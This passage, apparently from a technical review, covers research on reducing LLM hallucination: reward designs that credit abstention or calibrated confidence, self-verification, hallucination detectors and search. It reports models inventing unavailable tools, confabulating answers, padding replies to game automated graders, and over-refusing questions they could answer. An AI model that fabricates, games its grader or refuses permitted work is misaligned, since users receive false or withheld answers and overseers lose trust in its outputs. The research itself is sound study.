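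Models that had learned to reason in other ways showed the same pattern, but to very different degrees. With no tool available, the rate was 74.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Turning on thinking mode raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B, a difference of about four requests, and from 5.1% to 8.8% in Qwen3-32B. With an unsuitable tool, thinking mode raised the rate for Qwen3-8B from 36.2% to 56.8%. Thinking before answering therefore does not by itself produce rates near 90%.

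The wording of the tests may also have inflated the rates. In the test without tools, many requests named a missing tool and told the model to use it. In the test with an unsuitable tool, reasoning models were instructed to think first and then call functions, which could encourage them to call that tool anyway.

This behavior was hard to remove once the model had learned it. Telling the model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the rate when it had no tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training with DPO on pairs of honest and dishonest replies lowered that rate to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

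### When the same rewards reduce false answers

Right-or-wrong rewards can also improve recall. In the group of eight answers above, the one right answer could have been a fact the model had stored but rarely produced. Its advantage would still be +2.65, and reinforcing it would be useful.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this happens. Yang and colleagues used right-or-wrong rewards to improve their models' recall, and had the models answer directly so that reasoning traces wouldn't affect the results. Ma and Hewitt's model, which did write traces, gained about 10 points on TriviaQA. They note that earlier training on mathematics and code had not brought out the model's best reasoning about facts. That could help explain why, in Yao and colleagues' comparison, models trained only on mathematics did poorly while a model trained on trivia questions improved.

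The effect of better recall on the number of false answers depends on how often the model abstained before training. The error rate rises whenever the abstention rate falls by more percentage points than accuracy rises. If the model in Ma and Hewitt's experiment always answered, its error rate fell from 39.9% to 30.0%. If it had instead abstained on 20% of the questions before training and on none afterward, its error rate would have risen from 19.9% to 30.0%, with the same gain in accuracy.

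## Training rewards that credit "I don't know" and honest confidence

Right-or-wrong rewards give a false answer and "I don't know" the same score, so the simplest correction is to score false answers lower. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is a different team from the one that made SimpleQA. Other researchers reward a model for stating honestly how confident it is, or score the separate claims in a long answer.

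### A reward with three values

Suppose GRPO again samples eight answers to a question, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. With the new reward, the mean is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.696, which gives these advantages:

- right answer: (1 + 0.375) / 0.696 ≈ +1.98
- each abstention: (0 + 0.375) / 0.696 ≈ +0.54
- each wrong answer: (−1 + 0.375) / 0.696 ≈ −0.90

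Under the right-or-wrong reward, each abstention had an advantage of −0.38, the same as a wrong answer. When the reward gives credit for "I don't know", training reinforces abstentions, though it still reinforces the right answer more.

The advantage of abstaining depends on the other answers in the group. If four answers were right and one wrong, each abstention would get −0.54. A group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, as the first example shows, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with a right answer as discouraging it. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right, and nobody has to label which questions it can answer. This is the 50% threshold derived earlier for a penalty of 1.

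The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions designed for systems that look up documents. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two require combining several facts. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents, and another language model graded the answers. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four sets.

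| Model and setting | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

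When Llama answered from memory, its error rate fell by 32.6 points and its abstention rate rose by 33.7, while its accuracy barely changed. It confabulated less because it answered fewer questions, not because it recalled more facts. Its conditional hallucination rate fell from 78% to 30%. With documents, Llama's accuracy also rose by 6.7 points, so about a fifth of the fall in errors came from more correct answers. It may have learned to use the documents better. Qwen's accuracy fell slightly with documents and by about four points without them.

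Training mostly replaced wrong answers with right ones on CRAG questions that name two candidates and ask, for example, which is larger. Errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 100 such questions.

Larger models had fewer errors to remove. Llama-3.3-70B's error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. On the same questions, GPT-5 gave more wrong answers (28.3%) than Llama did after training, but also many more right ones (about 65%).

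Wei and colleagues also tried adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning. The error rate on CRAG stayed between 19.1% and 19.4%, and the balance of right and wrong answers did not improve.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

The main drawback of rewarding abstention is that a model may decline to answer questions it would have got right. Answering from memory, Llama had a share of correct answers 5.7 points lower with the three-valued reward than with the right-or-wrong one, but its share of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower. The three-valued reward therefore seems better for most uses.

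Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining, *a*. A guess that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing earns more than abstaining only when *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of *a* and tested it on CRAG with documents provided.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
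|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1. Nearly two thirds of the answers lost in the second step would therefore have been right, as expected when the confidence threshold for answering rises from 50% to 75%.

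Supervised training can produce much worse over-refusal. For R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right, and fine-tuned the model on these labels. Answering from memory, Qwen then got 11.3% of questions wrong and only 9.8% right. TruthRL had a similar error rate, 12.9%, but almost twice as many right answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, an R-Tuned model refused 91.3%, although it had solved 83.0% before training. The TruthRL version refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

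Over-refusal can also come from a poor grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded training answers with a simple rule-based program, the model learned to abstain on about 96% of CRAG questions, and none of its remaining answers were right. A likely reason is that such a program rejects right answers in unexpected wording. If the grader rejects a share e of right answers, answering pays only when

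p > 1 / (2(1 − e)).

If the grader rejects a quarter of correct answers, the model must be 67% sure before answering. If it rejects half, even an answer the model is certain of earns no more on average than abstaining. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the same grader would make training less efficient but would not make abstaining more attractive than answering.

The learned caution transferred only partly to other kinds of questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps, Llama still attempted 24.2% from memory and got two thirds of those wrong. A model that applied the 50% threshold correctly would have declined most of them. Qwen abstained much more on MuSiQue, but its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

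### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and report how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR. After its reasoning trace and answer, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

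c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, claiming certainty lowers the model's average reward by 0.49 compared with reporting 0.3. In general, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the true chance of being right and q is the stated confidence. The penalty (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, and p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so honesty about confidence doesn't conflict with accuracy.

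Some other scoring rules do create a conflict between accuracy and calibration. With a logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in a small guessing game in which the model saw a few random draws and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% for the Brier score. The logarithmic score caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, so the risk depends on the task. Accuracy did collapse when training rewarded calibration alone, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

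For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, with the latter calculated from the model's stated confidence.

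| Trained on → tested on | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA → six other tests | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics → mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics → five other tests | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, the confidence reward made the model far better calibrated while barely reducing its accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, the model was still much better calibrated than with the right-or-wrong reward, but there was still a large gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

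The limits of this training are clearest on closed-book questions. The model trained on HotpotQA with the confidence reward answered 60.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.06. On SimpleQA, it answered only 12.1% correctly, slightly fewer than before training, and its calibration error was 0.34. If that error came entirely from overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 46%.

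One SimpleQA question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered Laurence C. Smith with complete confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with a confidence of 0.25, and wrote in its analysis that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography. It still invented a name, but a reader who sees the low confidence has reason to doubt the answer. An application that displays only the answer would lose this benefit.

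RLCR makes the model less likely to present false answers as established fact. It doesn't reduce the number of false answers by making the model answer less, because the reward never gives it a reason to abstain. If the model states its confidence honestly, a guess with probability p of being right earns p² on average. That is tiny for an unknown birthday but still more than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. The SimpleQA results also don't show that the model knew or recalled more.

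RLCR can also make a model underconfident. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which the trained models answered about 91% of questions correctly, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the right-or-wrong reward. Damani and colleagues attribute the lower error to luck, because the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reported high confidence on every test and this one happened to be easy.

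Writing out an analysis of uncertainty improved both models' calibration, but the reward mattered much more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on unfamiliar tests. Adding it to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards only reduced that model's error from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on unfamiliar tests.

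### Abstaining or giving a number

Wei and colleagues argue that even a perfectly calibrated model will produce false answers if it answers every question, including those beyond its knowledge. Damani and colleagues object to rewarding abstention because it teaches a model only whether its confidence is above a threshold. They also suspect that a model that learns to decline hard questions will never learn to solve them, because it will stop trying.

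They tested this objection by training Qwen2.5-7B with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling these rewards and subtracting 1 gives TruthRL's values, so the incentive is the same. On HotpotQA, the model matched the RLCR model's accuracy of 62.1%, which gives little support to the worry about lost learning. On unfamiliar tests, it scored 54%, compared with 56.2% for the RLCR model. Its calibration was much worse, with an error of 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the unfamiliar tests, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the RLCR model.

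However, the researchers measured this after telling the model never to abstain, which suppressed the behavior it had learned. The comparison shows that training a model to abstain is a poor way to teach it graded confidence, but not which method leaves users with fewer false answers.

An application could combine the two by withholding answers below a chosen confidence. A cutoff of 0.5 would have blocked the invented oceanographer. But a cutoff works well only if right answers usually get higher confidence than wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the RLCR model gave the right one higher confidence about 73% of the time on TriviaQA and 69% on HotpotQA, but only 60% on SimpleQA. Guessing would give 50%. On obscure facts like those in SimpleQA, a cutoff would therefore either let through many false answers or block many of the few right ones.

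Stated confidence can also improve voting. When Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's confidence, the chosen answers were more accurate on average than with an ordinary majority vote.

### Long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, so a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't suit it. Nor is a simple count of true claims enough, because a model can raise its score without becoming more useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined three measures to make this harder. Let T be the number of checkable claims in the reply and F the number that web search results support. Let B be 1 if a language model prefers the reply to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a correctly formatted reply is

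F / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B.

The first term rewards precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. On its own, it can favor short, cautious replies. A reply with 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.91, while one with 20 supported claims out of 22 scores 0.87.

The second term rewards detail. With λ = 0.1, the scores become 1.15 and 1.17, so the longer reply wins. The logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before, which limits the benefit of padding.

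A model can still get both rewards with true statements that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term reduces the reward for such digressions, because the judge should score relevant replies higher. The judge may also score a fluent fabrication highly, but the precision term penalizes unsupported claims.

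The researchers checked claims with VeriScore, which uses language models to extract the claims from a reply and compare them with Google search results. It took about two minutes per reply, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write reasoning traces about factual questions, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's replies to the original model's.

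| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

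The version with the highest precision did worst when GPT-4o judged the replies, because it padded them with general facts. Adding the relevance term corrected this but lowered precision by a few points. A large detail reward brought the padding back and raised the number of unsupported claims per reply from about 11 to 17.

In their main version, Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and relevance but left out the detail term. The trained model made about 11 fewer unsupported claims and 5.5 more supported ones per reply than the original model, so it made fewer claims overall. The additional supported facts suggest better recall, but the model may also have learned to choose safer or better-known facts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

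DPO training on pairs of more and less precise replies reached almost the same precision, 67.8%. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, and they contained fewer supported claims. Precision also remained low on difficult subjects. In biographies, it rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported.

All the results depend on automatic graders. The researchers did not have people check the claims, citing an estimated cost of $4 per reply. They used different language models for the training rewards and the final tests, which reduces the risk that the trained model had learned to exploit one grader. But both graders split replies into claims and searched the web in much the same way, so they may make the same mistakes. A true but obscure claim counts as unsupported if the search misses it.

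*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces live searches with a checklist of facts prepared before training. It adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. Both methods score the final reply, while Li and Ng's FSPO also scores factual sentences in the reasoning trace.

### Limiting the damage from reasoning training

A developer may be able to avoid some confabulation without rewarding restraint at all. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, kept the usual right-or-wrong reward for mathematics and changed the penalty that holds a model close to its earlier copy. If training raises a token's probability from π₀ to π, the ordinary penalty is log(π/π₀). For a rise from 1% to 50%, this is about 3.9, which can prevent the model from adopting a useful new way of reasoning. CARE-RFT instead uses

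log[π / (απ + (1 − α)π₀)], with α = 0.8.

The penalty for the same rise is now only about 0.22, and the penalty for any rise is at most log(1/0.8), or 0.223. The method still strongly penalizes large reductions in a token's probability, to preserve what the model learned earlier.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. A MATH problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. SelfAware tests whether the model recognizes unanswerable questions.

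| Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| Ordinary penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| CARE-RFT | 60.0% | 46.5% | 35.5% | 0.132 |

CARE-RFT kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and avoided most of the damage elsewhere. Results were similar with two other training algorithms and with a 7B model. The 7B model's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.4% to 41.2% without a penalty, but only to 55.7% with CARE-RFT. The method preserved existing abilities but did not add knowledge or improve recall. The 3B model was still slightly less truthful than before training, and training still rewarded an abstention no more than a wrong answer.

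Li and colleagues think the damage occurs because the reward applies equally to every token in an answer, including true statements in a failed attempt. To test this, they trained versions of the model on only the successful or only the failed attempts, without a penalty. The TruthfulQA score fell to 37.9% with successful attempts and to 31% with failed ones. This fits their explanation, but the version trained on failed attempts also got worse at mathematics, so it may have deteriorated more generally.

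Kaplan and colleagues found that their penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model also protected facts when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary instructions. Accuracy on facts the model had known fell 7.4 points from its peak without the penalty and 1.7 points with it. The penalty also slightly improved how well the model followed instructions. Updating only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, limited the loss to 0.9 points, but the model followed instructions somewhat worse than after ordinary fine-tuning.

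## Checking claims by asking again or looking them up

Training can remove false claims, but a program can also check a model's draft before the user sees it. The program can have the model answer questions about its own claims or compare the claims with documents. Only documents can supply a fact the model never learned, but the system has to find the right ones and read them correctly.

### Chain-of-Verification

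Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own drafts from memory. The method has four steps, which they illustrate with a question that ChatGPT got wrong:

1. The model writes a draft. When asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
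2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims, such as where Clinton was born.
3. It answers these questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers. The new list begins with Trump instead of Clinton.

The third step works best if the model can't see the draft, because language models tend to repeat what is in their input. The researchers compared four versions. In the simplest, the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the second, it answered all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the third, it answered each question in a separate prompt. The fourth added a step in which the model explicitly compared each answer with the draft.

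These tests used Llama 65B, an early open model without reasoning training. The first two columns of figures show the share of listed names that were right, first for people of a given profession born in a given city, then for members of Wikipedia categories. The F1 score for closed-book questions combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it found. The last column shows the share of facts in biographies that an automatic checker found support for.

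| How the model checked | Birthplaces | Categories | Closed-book F1 | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 12% | 0.39 | 55.9% |
| Draft in view | 29% | 15% | 0.46 | 60.8% |
| All questions in a new prompt | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Each question in its own prompt | 32% | 22% | 0.48 | 63.7% |
| Own prompts, then a comparison | – | – | – | 71.4% |

Every version improved on the draft, and hiding the draft helped on all four tasks. Most of the improvement on the birthplace lists came from deleting names. With all questions in a new prompt, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost less. They shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, losing about four unsupported facts and half a supported one. On the closed-book questions, the model also gave more of the right answers.

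The method works because a model can often correctly answer a separate question about a fact that it gets wrong in a longer answer. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's birthplace lists were right, but Llama answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. The wording of the questions also mattered. On the Wikipedia categories, 22% of the names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to answer yes to a yes-or-no question whether or not the fact in it was right.

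Simply asking for more reasoning did not have this effect. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat got 8% of the names on its birthplace lists right, down from 12%, and gave more than twice as many wrong names per list. Later reasoning models have learned to use their reasoning traces better, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

### False beliefs that survive the check

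A check from memory can detect an error only if the model gives a different answer the second time. Suppose a model consistently gives the painter Watts's birth year as 1820 instead of 1817. Then 1820 will appear in both the draft and the check, even if the draft is hidden during the check, because the error comes from the model's weights. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm incorrect answers when it has no outside data, and that this is a particular problem in specialized fields such as engineering.

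For example, suppose a draft contains 100 false claims. Sixty are consistent errors, which the model repeats 95% of the time when asked again, and 40 are guesses, which it repeats only 10% of the time. The check will expose about 3 of the consistent errors and 36 of the guesses. The other 61 false claims remain, and a reader who knows that the model checked its answer may trust them more.

Detecting a guess also doesn't supply the right answer. If a model never learned someone's birthday, it will probably give one date in the draft and another in the check. The program can detect the mismatch, but choosing the second date would replace one made-up date with another. It has to delete the claim or say that it doesn't know. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own knowledge limits how much the method can improve an answer. Their best version had a higher share of supported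 facts in biographies than PerplexityAI, which searches the web and scored 61.6%, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

### Correcting mistakes in reasoning

Self-correction has also had mixed results in reasoning tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their first answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their answers, and sometimes did worse after the review.

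More recent models can correct some mistakes while still reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' solutions to mathematics problems and had the models continue from there. A range of open models often recovered, either by pointing out the error or by continuing with the right value without mentioning the error. Some of these models had not been trained to write long reasoning traces, so the researchers suggest that reasoning training strengthens an existing ability.

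This result is consistent with the limits on factual checks, because a model can redo a calculation but can check a birth year only against its memory. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and a model may more easily reject a mistake it would not have made than one it would make itself. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models turn many right answers to factual questions into wrong ones when they think.

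### Reasoning and false alarms

A separate model can check answers instead, sometimes against a document. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025; published at EACL 2026) tested whether models detect hallucinations and unsafe text better when they reason first. In the hallucination task, the model received a question, a passage and an answer, and had to decide whether the passage supported the answer. The questions came from six datasets, including ones on medicine and finance.

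Each detector gives a probability that the answer is unsupported, and the system flags the answer if this probability is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the system raises fewer false alarms (supported answers flagged by mistake) but misses more unsupported answers. The table shows accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, then the share of unsupported answers each detector caught when the threshold allowed at most 1% or 5% false alarms. Lynx-8B is a version of Llama trained for this task, and the others are general models.

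| Detector, without → with reasoning | Accuracy | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% | 59.0% → 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% | 64.1% → 65.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% | 65.6% → 69.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% | 69.6% → 68.2% |

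Reasoning raised average accuracy for nine of the ten models tested. But when false alarms had to stay below 1%, all ten caught fewer unsupported answers with reasoning, though the drop was small for K2-Think. With a 5% limit, the difference mostly disappeared.

If 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, Lynx-8B with reasoning catches about 83 of them at the default threshold, but it also flags about 156 of the 900 supported answers. Most of the answers rewritten or blocked by an application that acts on every flag would therefore be supported. If the threshold is set to allow only nine false alarms, Lynx-8B catches about 35 unsupported answers with reasoning and 46 without.

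Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Reasoning pushes the detector's probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when the detector is wrong. In one example from the safety task, the probability it gave that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the trace. If reasoning leads a detector to give 20 supported answers scores of 0.99, a system that can tolerate only nine false alarms must set its threshold above 0.99. It then misses every unsupported answer that scores below that threshold. Without reasoning, the detector makes more mistakes overall, but it gives many of them moderate scores that a strict threshold filters out.

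The pattern varied by dataset. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It already made few false alarms on this dataset. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%, and on the other datasets the average usually did about as well as the better mode. A system that needs few false alarms could therefore run the detector with and without reasoning and average the scores.

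### Searching documents instead of possible texts

Tree search explores texts that the model might write, while a search engine looks through existing documents. This difference matters most when the model never learned the answer, such as an obscure person's birthday, because a single query may find a page that states it.

A program can combine tree search with looking things up by making queries part of the tree. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for questions that require several documents, described in *Holistically Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Intricate Information Seeking*. One example question asks for the release dates of all the studio albums by the band Destiny's Child. An ordinary search may find pages on four or five albums and miss the last one, *Destiny Fulfilled*.

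In their system, the model first writes a checklist of what it needs to find out. Each node of the tree holds a query, the current checklist and notes on the findings so far. The program selects a promising node in the usual way, and the model proposes three further queries aimed at unfinished items. For each query, the program runs a Google search, and the model picks a document and adds a summary of the relevant part to the notes.

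The model then scores the new node itself, which avoids the cost of rollouts. The reward is the product of two scores:

reward = (query score) × (document score).

The query score is 1 if the query addresses an unfinished item and 0 if it doesn't. The document score is 2 if the retrieved text fully answers the query, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is 0 if a sensible query finds nothing useful or if an irrelevant query finds a useful document. The program passes the reward up the tree, and the model updates the checklist. The model can add items during the search, for instance when a page shows that the band made more albums than expected. The search ends when the checklist is complete or the program reaches its limits, and the model then writes the answer from the notes.

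On FanOutQA, whose questions require facts about several people or things, the system reached 58.4% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy fell to 55.0% without the checklist, and to 52.6% in a version that also replaced the tree with a single sequence of queries, so both parts seem to have helped. The larger GPT-4o scored 44.1% from memory and 58.0% with ordinary document retrieval.

The system also did better on average across four other question sets. With GPT-4o-mini, 49.0% of its answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 39.6% for the best alternative and 33.7% from memory. But on HotpotQA, the best alternative scored about three points higher. The samples were small. The paper reports 130 questions per set, though its percentages fit 170. Some of the advantage may also come from a better search engine, since the system used Google while the basic retrieval method searched only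 Wikipedia.

Ren and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not how many false claims they contained or how often the models abstained. Their document score also measures whether a text answers the query, not whether it is true, so a page with a wrong release date would earn the full 2 points. In their tree-search survey, Wei and colleagues describe checks on such tasks as only partial and suggest scoring a path for these tasks by its weakest step, because one wrong fact can ruin an answer that depends on every fact in the path. Ren and colleagues average the rewards instead and rely on the checklist to catch gaps.

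### Learning when to query

This system depends on prompts to decide what to search for. Reinforcement learning can instead train a model to decide when to query. The model's actions then include sending queries as well as writing text, and the retrieved documents become part of the state.

What the model learns depends on the penalty for each query and the reward for each outcome. Suppose a search leads to the right answer 95% of the time, each query deducts 0.1 points, and the model's answer from memory has probability *p* of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, searching earns 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 on average and answering from memory earns *p*, so the model should search when *p* is below 85%. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, searching earns 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.80 and answering from memory earns 2*p* − 1. Penalizing wrong answers therefore makes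 searching worthwhile in more cases, since the model should now search whenever *p* is below 90%.

The penalty matters even more when a search finds nothing, because a right-or-wrong reward would still favor guessing. Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces any useless queries in a successful attempt. Scoring each query could reduce this problem. Yin and colleagues found that a model that has learned to depend on a tool may invent one when that tool is missing.

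### HalluHard

For short factual questions, web search nearly solves the problem. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and that about 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers. The paper's own test is much harder because it requires long, detailed answers with citations over several turns of conversation.

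HalluHard has 950 starting questions, 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the rest on papers with more than 1,000. After each of the first two replies, another language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

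A judging program, built around GPT-5-mini, then extracts individual claims and searches the web for the cited sources. It reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. In one example, a claim passes the first check but fails the second. It cites the real SimpleQA paper as evidence that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

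For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 starting questions per field and up to five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 per field. For programming, they checked all 600 replies and counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, import or function call. The table shows these rates for some of the models, all from 2025.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
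|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 58.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 75.8% | 56.4% | 89.0% | 90.1% | 67.8% |
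| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.8% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 74.6% |

Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Thinking made a much smaller difference, lowering GPT-5.2's average by 5 points and leaving DeepSeek's about the same. But web search slightly raised Claude's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's in law.

A true statement with the wrong citation also counts as hallucinated, so the 60% rate for Claude isn't the share of its statements that were false. Without web access, the model had to recall the source as well as the fact. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question.

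On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately.

| Model | Faulty reference | Content the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
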